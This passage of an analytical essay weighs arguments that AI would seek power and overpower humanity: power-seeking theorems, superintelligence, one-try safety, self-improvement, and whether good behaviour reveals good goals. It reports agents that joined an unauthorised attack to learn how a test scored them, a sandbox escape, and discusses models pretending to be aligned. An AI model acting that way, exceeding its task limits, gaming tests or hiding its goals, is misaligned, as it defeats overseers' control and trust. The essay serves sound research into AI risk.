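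Catastrophic pursuit adds a claim about how far agents would go to gain power. Nearly everyone seeks some money, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state seeking power need not obliterate every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

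These comparisons show that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. They are weaker evidence that AI systems would show restraint, because people and states have human values and an intelligent machine might not. Defenders of the claim that AI systems would show restraint therefore need evidence about the values those systems will have, or an argument that works whatever those values are.

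### The argument from misalignment

The most common informal argument concerns the values. Thorstad reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. People will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents.
2. Misaligned agents would be likely to seek certain things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.
3. So a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek them to that degree.

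The system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned in a weak sense, and line 1 is easy to support if that is all "misaligned" means. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept chopping as fast as it could in new environments and caused deforestation. But evidence of weak misalignment is not a reason to accept line 2.

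Thorstad describes two stronger senses that would make line 2 plausible. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives some kinds of human disempowerment far less negative value than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount would outweigh the harm. Suppose an agent gives each cup of green tea a value of 1 and the disempowerment of humanity a value of −1,000,000. If taking control would let it serve ten million more cups, the tea outweighs the harm. But if the total value it gives to tea can never exceed 1,000, no amount of tea can outweigh the harm. So a preference that looks trivial for each cup could become dangerous in an agent that can act on a vast scale, if the value keeps adding up without limit. The example doesn't show whether training produces such values.

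In the strong sense, line 2 is almost true by definition, because an agent that would gain from disempowering humanity and barely minds doing so is likely to try if it can. Line 1 then becomes the claim that people will soon deploy many such agents, which is very close to the conclusion.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the arguer supports line 1. Someone who cites the tomato experiment and then relies on the strong sense in line 2 is equivocating. Someone who uses the strong sense throughout but defends line 1 only by saying that advanced AI is dangerous is begging the question. If they instead defend line 1 with evidence about how training shapes an agent's values, they commit neither fault. Their premise is still close to their conclusion, but a reader who doubts the conclusion can examine the evidence.

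The evidence is suggestive but thin. Developers often reward a stand-in for what they want, goals that work in training can go wrong elsewhere, and a system with bad goals might hide them. Thorstad replies that many examples come from very simple systems, and that none shows anything close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material. The argument therefore gives a neutral reader reason to believe only the weaker conclusion that people will deploy some agents with unintended goals.

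### Turner and colleagues' theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) presents a mathematical argument that considers all possible rewards at once, in an attempt to avoid the question of which values AI systems will have.

They use a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives every state a number. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards weighted by a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the highest possible total.

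Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula averages over the possible reward functions. V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

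Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to a neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

The theorem also requires a definition of "most goals". Turner and colleagues take any reward function and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. They then count how many of these rearrangements, or permutations, make each of two actions the better one. Roughly, they prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is better under at least as many permutations as the second.

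Suppose an agent must choose between being shut down forever and working forever in room A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so it will choose the state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Shutdown is best in six of them, or a quarter, and one of the rooms is best in the other three-quarters. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orderings. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If one move leads to immediate death and the others keep thousands of possible futures open, staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

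The paper's definition of power does not by itself imply that agents seek power, as a counterexample in the paper shows. One route gives access to three end states, and a more direct route gives access to two of the same three. The longer route leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards it is the better choice only a third of the time, when the extra end state is the best one. Turner and colleagues therefore had to prove the link between power and optimal choice, and a reader can check their proof without having a view about AI risk.

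The theorem covers keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which falls short of catastrophic pursuit. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Thorstad adds that an agent could seek power in their sense to save the whales. He also argues that avoiding shutdown belongs to a later step in the case for catastrophe, because it would help explain why people could not stop an AI that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try.

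### Adding states to reverse the count

Thorstad tests the counting method by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network.

Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the three rooms are as before. The agent could now settle in any of twelve states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so Dreamland contains the best state in 75% of the orderings. By the reasoning used to predict that the agent would avoid shutdown, we should now expect it to go to Dreamland and stay there.

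Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument face a dilemma. If they accept this prediction, developers can easily make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If they answer that an intelligent agent would see that all forms of counting sheep are much alike, they are no longer treating every ordering as equally likely. An agent that values all nine states equally is in effect choosing among four places again, and Dreamland is best a quarter of the time.

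States are as hard to count as goals are, which weakens a defender's reply that real shutdown is a single state and that nobody is planning to build Dreamland. A modeller who split each room into a hundred states would make Dreamland look unattractive again. To justify one division over another, the modeller would have to know which differences matter to a trained system's goals, and the counting argument was appealing because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

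### Are all permutations equally likely?

To predict the behaviour of a real system from the theorem, someone would need an argument like this:

1. Under most permutations of any reward function, avoiding shutdown is the best choice.
2. A real system is about equally likely to have any of those permutations as its goals. (Unstated.)
3. So a real system will probably avoid shutdown.

Line 1 is a theorem, at least for environments with the right structure. Line 2 is another form of the claim that all goals are equally likely. It assumes that training does not select among goals, which a neutral reader has no reason to accept.

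The four-state example shows how much line 2 matters. Suppose training makes each of the six orderings that favour shutdown w times as likely as each of the other eighteen. The probability that the system prefers shutdown is then w/(w + 3), which is 25% if w is 1 and 75% if w is 9. Training could also make the orderings that favour shutdown less likely than the others, because developers want agents that finish their tasks, and an agent can't do that once it is switched off. If w is 1/3, the probability falls to 10%. The theorem gives no information about w.

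Turner and colleagues do not assert line 2. In a footnote they say that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and they later observe that AI designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this difficulty "must be argued for, not assumed".

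He illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but his upbringing and moral learning made those values unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more permutations that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

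The example depends on AI training being roughly as effective as a decent upbringing, which is also in dispute. But it does show that the number of bad possibilities is a poor guide to their probability. Even Bostrom treats instrumental convergence as only one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. Another is to ask what goal its designers meant to give it, if they are competent enough to succeed. (The third applies to copies of human minds, which might inherit human motives.)

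When someone uses the theorem with all goals weighted equally to predict what real systems will do, the argument persuades only people who already agree that training does not select goals. The theorem alone gives a neutral reader reason to accept a weaker claim, that developers who want an AI to accept being switched off will have to aim for that deliberately.

### If goals really were random

The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney have each examined what would follow if an agent's goals were random. Their results help show which conclusions follow from instrumental reasoning alone and which depend on training.

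In Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, the agent is a superintelligence named Sia whose desires come from a random draw. Gallow says there is a "bias" towards a kind of choice if Sia is more likely to make it than she would be if she picked among her options blindly. He finds three biases:

- Sia tends to leave less to chance. A gamble averages good and bad outcomes, so it is seldom the very best of several options.
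- She tends to avoid having her desires changed, as Bostrom predicted.
- She tends to prefer choices that give her more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. He also argues that disempowering humanity might reduce Sia's options, for instance by leaving fewer agents for her to interact with. Critics of AI risk should be careful with these negative findings because, as Bales and colleagues point out, they also assume that desires are random. They are therefore no better than the positive findings as a guide to systems whose goals come from training.

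In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney gives a qualified defence of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. His random agent maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and nobody knows in advance which outcomes it values. He proves that if one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option. If the extra lotteries expand its possibilities in every direction, it is almost certain to choose that option, and will accept some loss or risk to do so. Survival usually counts as more powerful than destruction, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, as if it had been destroyed.

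Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it trivially useful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without sacrifice, then more of it can never hurt. This is a fair objection to arguments that start from that definition and conclude that an AI would seize power stations, since seizing a power station does require sacrifices. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not empty, because they show when an agent would make sacrifices to gain more power. He concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option will rarely include everything another offers.

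When options involve trade-offs, it may be impossible to say which gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Consider one agent that values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, and another that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

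| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating an outcome | Expected utility of boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three good outcomes) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should eliminate the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please should boost the good one. So we can't predict an agent's choice by asking which option gives it more power unless we know something about what sort of agent it is. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can avoid this problem in every case.

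He thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would find this tempting, unless they already expected a very good outcome without it or seeking it had very serious downsides. If future AI systems live in a world with many competing powers, as people do now, the thesis may predict little about their behaviour. The prediction therefore depends partly on whether an AI could gain near-absolute power, which is a separate question.

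Tarsney also notes that gaining power need not mean taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be random, or close to it. His results therefore support the claim that power is useful, and the claim that an agent would pursue it if the agent's goals are unknown and it maximises expected utility. They do not establish that real systems would pursue power catastrophically.

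### What AI agents have done

These models leave out how trained systems behave, which we can observe. Thorstad ran a small test based on a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it said no and explained why that would be wrong.

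The answer is further evidence that language models understand what people value, but weak evidence about whether they pursue it, because Thorstad asked the model what it would do and did not observe its behavior. GPT-4o is also old by the standards of late 2026, and Thorstad called it far from the best model. The same model gave malicious answers after further training on insecure code, so its good answers depended on how developers had trained it.

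More recent evidence comes from agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on another company, mainly to learn how an automated test would score them, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

This finding supports pursuit. As far as METR, an independent evaluator, could tell, the agents were not after power for its own sake. They sought unauthorised access and information because these would help them get a good score, as the thesis predicts. The evidence does not depend on goals being random, so someone who rejects the counting argument can still accept it. It also weakens the reassurance Thorstad draws from GPT-4o's answer, because these agents knowingly exceeded the limits of their task, which is closer to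 robbing a bank in his example than to earning a salary.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, however, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been asked to do. Agents doing other work might behave differently. The September sandbox escape that Constantin reported suggests the problem was not confined to one test, though an escape alone does not reveal a motive.

The July incident is much weaker evidence that agents would seek power to the point of catastrophe. Learning how a test is scored is a limited aim, and METR's finding about motive does not show that the agents would have accepted permanently disempowering humanity to achieve it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown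 AI takeover". She cites the scale of the agents' cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their willingness to deceive, and thinks another jump of the same size could be enough to start a takeover.

Cotra saw the evidence firsthand, and a rapid change in behaviour is a good reason to expect more change. But nobody can measure how far cheating on a test is from taking over the world, so her 50% figure expresses alarm rather than a measurement. Someone who doubts that AI will seek control over humanity can accept everything METR found and still expect agents to stop well short of seeking it. To change this reader's mind, researchers would need evidence about how much harm agents will accept to complete a task, and whether that amount grows with the size of the task.

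## Would a superintelligence win by definition?

An AI that wanted control over humanity would still have to be able to take it. The usual argument that a superintelligence could do so is short:

1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. If a superintelligence tried to defeat humanity, it would succeed.
3. So people will build something that would defeat humanity if it tried.

The argument is valid, and line 2 can sound too obvious to need a reason. Whether it needs one depends on what "superintelligence" means.

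Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system thinks across virtually all "domains of interest", and his definition does not mention winning. People also use the word more loosely to mean something that can achieve whatever it wants. They rely on this looser sense when they answer every proposed obstacle, whether a locked door, an army or a missing fact, by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it because it is so much smarter than us.

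In the looser sense, line 2 is true by definition, so the conclusion depends entirely on line 1. Faster chips and better test scores don't establish line 1, just as evidence that doctors are improving wouldn't show that anyone will ever train a doctor who can cure every disease. This version of the argument therefore persuades only people who already accept its conclusion.

Bostrom's definition can beg the question in the same way if "domains of interest" includes conquering countries. Planning a war is a cognitive task, but winning one also takes weapons, supplies and luck. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world could do the same, though Chilson goes too far in blaming the definition alone. A thermostat steers a room's temperature without threatening anyone, so the definition begs the question only if "superhuman steering" already means steering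 well enough to beat everybody's combined resistance.

### How much intelligence buys

With Bostrom's definition, line 2 needs the further premise that a large enough lead in cognitive work would bring enough power to overcome everyone who resisted. Greater intelligence is not always enough to win. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because a player who makes no mistakes can always draw.

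Some limits on what a superintelligence could do are physical, since factories take time to build. Others concern information. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Other limits are social, since a general's plan achieves nothing if the soldiers won't follow it.

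But these limits apply to people too, and a superintelligence would only have to do better than its opponents. If it could not guess a password, it could bribe someone for it. Conquerors have often taken over societies they barely understood, which weakens Chilson's point that societies are too complex to predict. Bales and colleagues list some ways a very capable system might turn thinking into power, including disinformation campaigns, new military technology and stock market profits.

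Chess provides some independent support for the missing premise. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today nobody expects a person to win a match against the best programs. We can predict that the program will win without knowing which moves it will play. So the fact that nobody can describe exactly how a superintelligence would win is not a good objection to line 2. But chess players start with the same pieces, see the whole board and follow fixed rules. A program that started with only its king and pawns would lose to a good club player, and a new AI might start with far fewer resources than humanity has.

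Human dominance over other species is evidence from a much messier contest. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide. Yet we have never managed to get rid of rats, and people 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but did not dominate other species as we do. Our power also came from larger populations, tools and knowledge that built up over many generations. An AI could learn much of that knowledge from text, but people would still own the factories and the weapons, at least at first.

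Recent AI results narrow the gap between games and the real world. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 used their computing skill to gain access that nobody had given them. This matters because much of modern life runs on computers. But people kept control and investigated afterwards, and breaking into a company falls far short of defeating a society that is fighting back.

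Together, these three kinds of evidence give a neutral reader reason to believe that a system with a very large cognitive lead would be a dangerous opponent, and that its chances would depend on its resources and how soon people noticed. That conclusion is much weaker than line 3's claim that "it would succeed."

### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares use the claim that a superintelligence would win to argue that making one safe is unlike other engineering. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote the central passage, which divides history into a time before AI can overpower us and a time after. Afterwards, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". With its unstated premise added, the argument is roughly this:

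1. At some point AI will become able to kill everyone and to resist any attempt to change its goals.
2. Engineers can learn from a failed safety method only before that point, because afterwards a serious failure kills everyone.
3. Conditions will change so much at that point that methods which worked before are likely to fail. (Unstated.)
4. So the methods must work on the first try, and they probably won't.

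"After" means the time when an attempt would succeed, so the phrase "because it would succeed" does not beg the question. Lines 1 and 2 support the claim that the methods must work on the first try. The claim that they will probably fail depends on line 3.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded a company that works on automating jobs, reject the sharp division between before and after. They argue that power comes in degrees. For example, nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, but it could not take over the world either. They also imagine people genetically engineering their descendants to be more intelligent over many generations. The descendants could eventually defeat everyone else, but society would have many chances to notice and correct problems along the way. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, and point out that language models became far more controllable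 between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) replies that a gradual process can still allow only one try. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. In 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest, where the French command had expected the terrain to delay them. France could survive losing many small battles, but not the war. Although the German troops crossed the border one battalion after another, France had no time to learn from the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

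Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, makes the idea more exact. He ties the first critical try to the moment when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. This could happen in four ways:

- A single AI could take over without help from others.
- Several AIs could take over by coordinating.
- Several AIs could disempower people by seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating.
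- The same could happen over a longer period, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from having such an advantage, and should try to. If development continues unabated, he thinks some group of AIs will probably have one eventually, because people will need powerful AIs to keep other powerful AIs in check. None of this requires a sudden jump in ability. There could be a first moment when people depend on what AI systems choose to do, even if nobody recognises it at the time.

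That moment need not be very dangerous. Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after practising in similar enough conditions. So "we get one try" and "we cannot learn enough beforehand" are separate claims, and failure is likely only if both are true.

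### What carries over from weaker systems

The dispute is therefore about how much engineers can learn from AI systems that are too weak to overpower anyone. Suppose a safety method has ten flaws that would each be fatal in a superintelligence, and tests on weaker systems have a 90% chance of revealing each one in time, independently of the others. The probability that engineers find all ten is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the chance of finding each flaw is 99%, the probability of finding all ten is about 90%, and if it is 50%, about 0.1%. If there is only one fatal flaw, a 90% chance of finding it is enough for a 90% chance of success. Both sides can agree that testing is valuable and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how many fatal flaws there are and how likely tests are to reveal each one.

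Yudkowsky supports line 3 with analogies. He argues that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993 despite careful preparation, and he argues that its engineers understood space far better than anyone understands what goes on inside an AI. A neutral reader can check these examples without first accepting that AI is dangerous, and they show that success in safe conditions can mislead. But he chose projects that failed. The Moon landing was also novel and hard to rehearse, yet it succeeded, so we can't infer from his examples how often such projects fail. One commenter on the essay similarly objected that the disagreement is about quantities that the essay doesn't establish.

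Barnett and colleagues leave the opposite premise unsupported. Their argument requires that lessons from weaker systems will still apply to systems that could win, and that people will have time to use them. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that iteration works while the developer is in charge, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that too, so it does little to distinguish the two views. The Microsoft example shows that partial power exists, but not that AI systems will stay at that level for long. Genetic enhancement is a doubtful guide for another reason, which S.K. observes in a line-by-line response to the essay: enhanced humans would keep most human instincts. S.K. also argues that misalignment at an intermediate stage might go unnoticed, though the main illustration is a fictional forecast, *AI 2027*.

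The one-try argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe only that people may come to depend on the goals of AI systems they can no longer overpower, and that a serious mistake could then be permanent. The reply from Barnett and colleagues supports only the conclusion that there will probably be useful failures to learn from before then. The number of those failures depends partly on how fast AI improves.

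### Will AI improve itself rapidly?

The singularity hypothesis predicts a period of rapid improvement once AI systems can contribute to AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. Bales and colleagues summarise the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 argument for it:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI that surpasses most humans.
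3. If there is AI that surpasses most humans, there will soon be AI far beyond human level.
4. So there will be AI far beyond human level.

Chalmers adds that disasters or a decision to stop could interrupt the process. He supports line 3 with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% better than itself, the 25th successor is almost eleven times as good as the original. If the improvement instead halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

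The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that Chalmers had not given enough reason to prefer proportionality to diminishing returns, and argued that the recent rapid growth in AI capabilities would probably level off. He also found Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to remain easy to improve unconvincing. Bales and colleagues add that "proportionate" may not mean anything here, because we might be able to rank systems by intelligence without being able to say that one is twice as intelligent as another. They still think the proportionality thesis is less outlandish than it seems, because it only has to hold for enough steps to get far beyond human level. Without evidence, though, accepting the thesis comes very close to assuming the explosion it is meant to explain, so a reader who is undecided about the explosion will be undecided about the thesis too.

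OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence. It measures how much the company's coding agents help its researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of task, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. It also says that humans are still central to the work, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

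METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses how much faster research is going overall, which success on tasks does not show. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate is that the pace at which Anthropic improves its models on well-defined tasks has doubled, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

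This is independent support for the feedback loop, because someone who doubts an explosion can still accept the measurements. They also count somewhat against Thorstad's expectation of levelling off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that research does have steep diminishing returns, so AI must have sped up the research work itself by far more than a factor of two. That makes AI's present effect look larger, but it also makes the next doubling of the pace look harder. For example, if the pace of progress rises with the square root of research work, doubling the pace takes four times the work and quadrupling it takes sixteen times.

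A single doubling is consistent with both a runaway process and one that soon levels off. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see whether each improvement in AI raises the pace of research by as much as the one before. On current evidence, a neutral reader has reason to believe that AI is already speeding up AI research, which is a weaker claim than the singularity hypothesis.

Even a modest speed-up matters to the one-try dispute. Suppose that at the old pace AI would take two years to go from being as powerful as Microsoft to being able to overpower everyone, and that finding and fixing a safety problem takes three months. Developers would have time for eight rounds of correction at that pace but only four at double the pace, unless AI also sped up the safety work. OpenAI's tally of its researchers' contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September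 2026, but EconoTimes reports that the company linked the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the July attack.

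## Whether good behaviour is evidence of good goals

Developers can correct a safety problem only if they notice it, and they look for problems mainly by watching how their models behave. Today's models are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. But in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that it reveals little about the models' goals:

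1. Developers train a model until it looks friendly.
2. A model with friendly goals would pass that training, and so would a model with strange goals that happen to produce friendly behaviour in ordinary conditions.
3. So friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals.

Few people dispute line 1, and a sceptic can check some of the support for line 2. A model can play a sea captain on request without becoming one. ChatGPT has encouraged psychotic people's delusions, even though it will explain that doing so is harmful. In another part of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the machinery that picks which mask an AI wears is what matters, not any one mask.

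The argument is strongest against what models say about themselves, because training directly rewards them for saying they are there to help. It is weaker against a long record of conduct in situations that nobody trained for. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that most goals that would lead an AI to play a friendly role would have disastrous results if a powerful AI pursued them hard. That claim relies on counting possible goals, which is a poor guide to the goals training produces. Line 3 doesn't depend on that claim, but a prediction of disaster needs something like it.

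### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why training might produce strange goals by comparing it to natural selection. Selection made our ancestors good at passing on their genes, but it did so through urges, such as a liking for sex, rather than a desire to spread genes. Those urges led to reproduction in the conditions of the time. Contraception later let people satisfy the urge without reproducing, and birth rates fell. In the same way, developers who reward a model for being helpful might give it drives that stop producing helpfulness when the model has new options.

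Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can alter only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, can alter every connection in the network. They think gradient descent resembles human learning more than evolution, and that you do get what you train for. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

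The difference is real, and it removes one reason to expect a model's goals to end up far from the intended ones. But the comparison with upbringing has problems. S.K. points out that societies have also taught people to condemn extramarital sex, with much less success. And someone who condemns moneylending at home may believe that it is wrong or may only want the neighbours' approval. Nobody could tell which until that person lived among people who accept moneylending.

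Gradient descent faces the same difficulty. It controls a network's connections precisely, but it adjusts them to improve results on the training examples, where two different goals can produce equally good results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples that don't depend on a comparison with evolution. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

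So the analogy and these cases together give a neutral reader reason to believe the weaker conclusion that training can instil a stand-in for the intended goal. They do not show how often this happens in advanced models, or that the stand-in would lead a model to harm anyone.

### The office cookies

Barnett and colleagues think line 3 protects the theory from all evidence. People talk to models every day in situations that never came up in training, and give them new tools, yet rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. If Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss all of this as trained-in friendliness, it is hard to see what could count against their theory.

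The critics add that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone. They argue that poisoning is implausible without specific evidence of a plot, even if most possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. The critics also call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, complaining that the two never predicted that models with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, but later maintained that their theory had always been compatible with this.

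The cookie example describes a deliberate deceiver, but line 2 does not require one. Prehistoric people had no hidden plan to invent contraception. Similarly, a model could behave well without intending to deceive anyone, because its odd goals coincide with helpfulness for now. Suppose this coincidence is accidental, and each new kind of situation has a 1% chance of exposing the difference between the model's goals and helpfulness. The chance that the difference would stay hidden through 500 such situations is less than 1%. A varied record of good behaviour is therefore strong evidence against accidental friendliness, but much weaker evidence against deliberate deception, because a deceiver would avoid exposing itself.

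In reply to the point about plotting, S.K. says that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. This is a fair reason not to expect a serious attempt yet, but it explains only why a skilful deceiver would wait. Less skilful ones should sometimes have given themselves away, so evidence can count against the theory more than the reply may suggest.

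### Good behaviour and three hypotheses

Suppose a reader considers three hypotheses about a model: it is well-meaning, openly bad, or pretending. "Pretending" here means having bad goals but behaving well for now, whether on purpose or by coincidence. A well-meaning or pretending model always behaves well, and an openly bad one never does. The reader then sees only good behaviour.

| Hypothesis | Before | After |
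|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Pretending | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| Openly bad | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bad goals of either kind | 0.50 | 0.286 |

The arithmetic is the same as in the zebra case. The probabilities of the two remaining hypotheses add up to 0.70, and dividing each by 0.70 gives its new probability.

Each side is partly right. Good behaviour is evidence against bad goals, because their total probability falls from 0.50 to 0.286. But it cannot distinguish a well-meaning model from one that is pretending, because the odds between them stay at five to two however long the good behaviour lasts. Someone who grows more suspicious of pretence after seeing a model behave well is also reasoning correctly, as long as they admit that they are less worried about bad goals overall.

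How much good behaviour reassures a reader depends on how they divide the probability of bad goals. In the next table, the total probability of bad goals before the observation is always 0.50, and only the division changes.

| Pretending, before | Openly bad, before | Bad goals of either kind, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.020 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.286 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.474 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |

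Good behaviour is almost conclusive evidence of good goals in the first row, where hardly any models with bad goals would pretend to have good ones, but it is no evidence in the last row, where all of them would.

A high starting probability that a model is pretending needs a reason. Someone undecided can examine the argument "Training punishes bad behaviour, so a model with bad goals would learn to hide them." But "Advanced AI has alien goals, so a friendly model must be hiding them" uses the conclusion as a premise. Someone who reasons in the second way might start with a probability of 0.02 that the model is well-meaning, 0.90 that it is pretending and 0.08 that it is openly bad. Good behaviour would then raise the probability that it is well-meaning only to about 0.022. This person could truthfully report that ten years of good behaviour had barely changed their view, but only because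 of the probabilities they started with.

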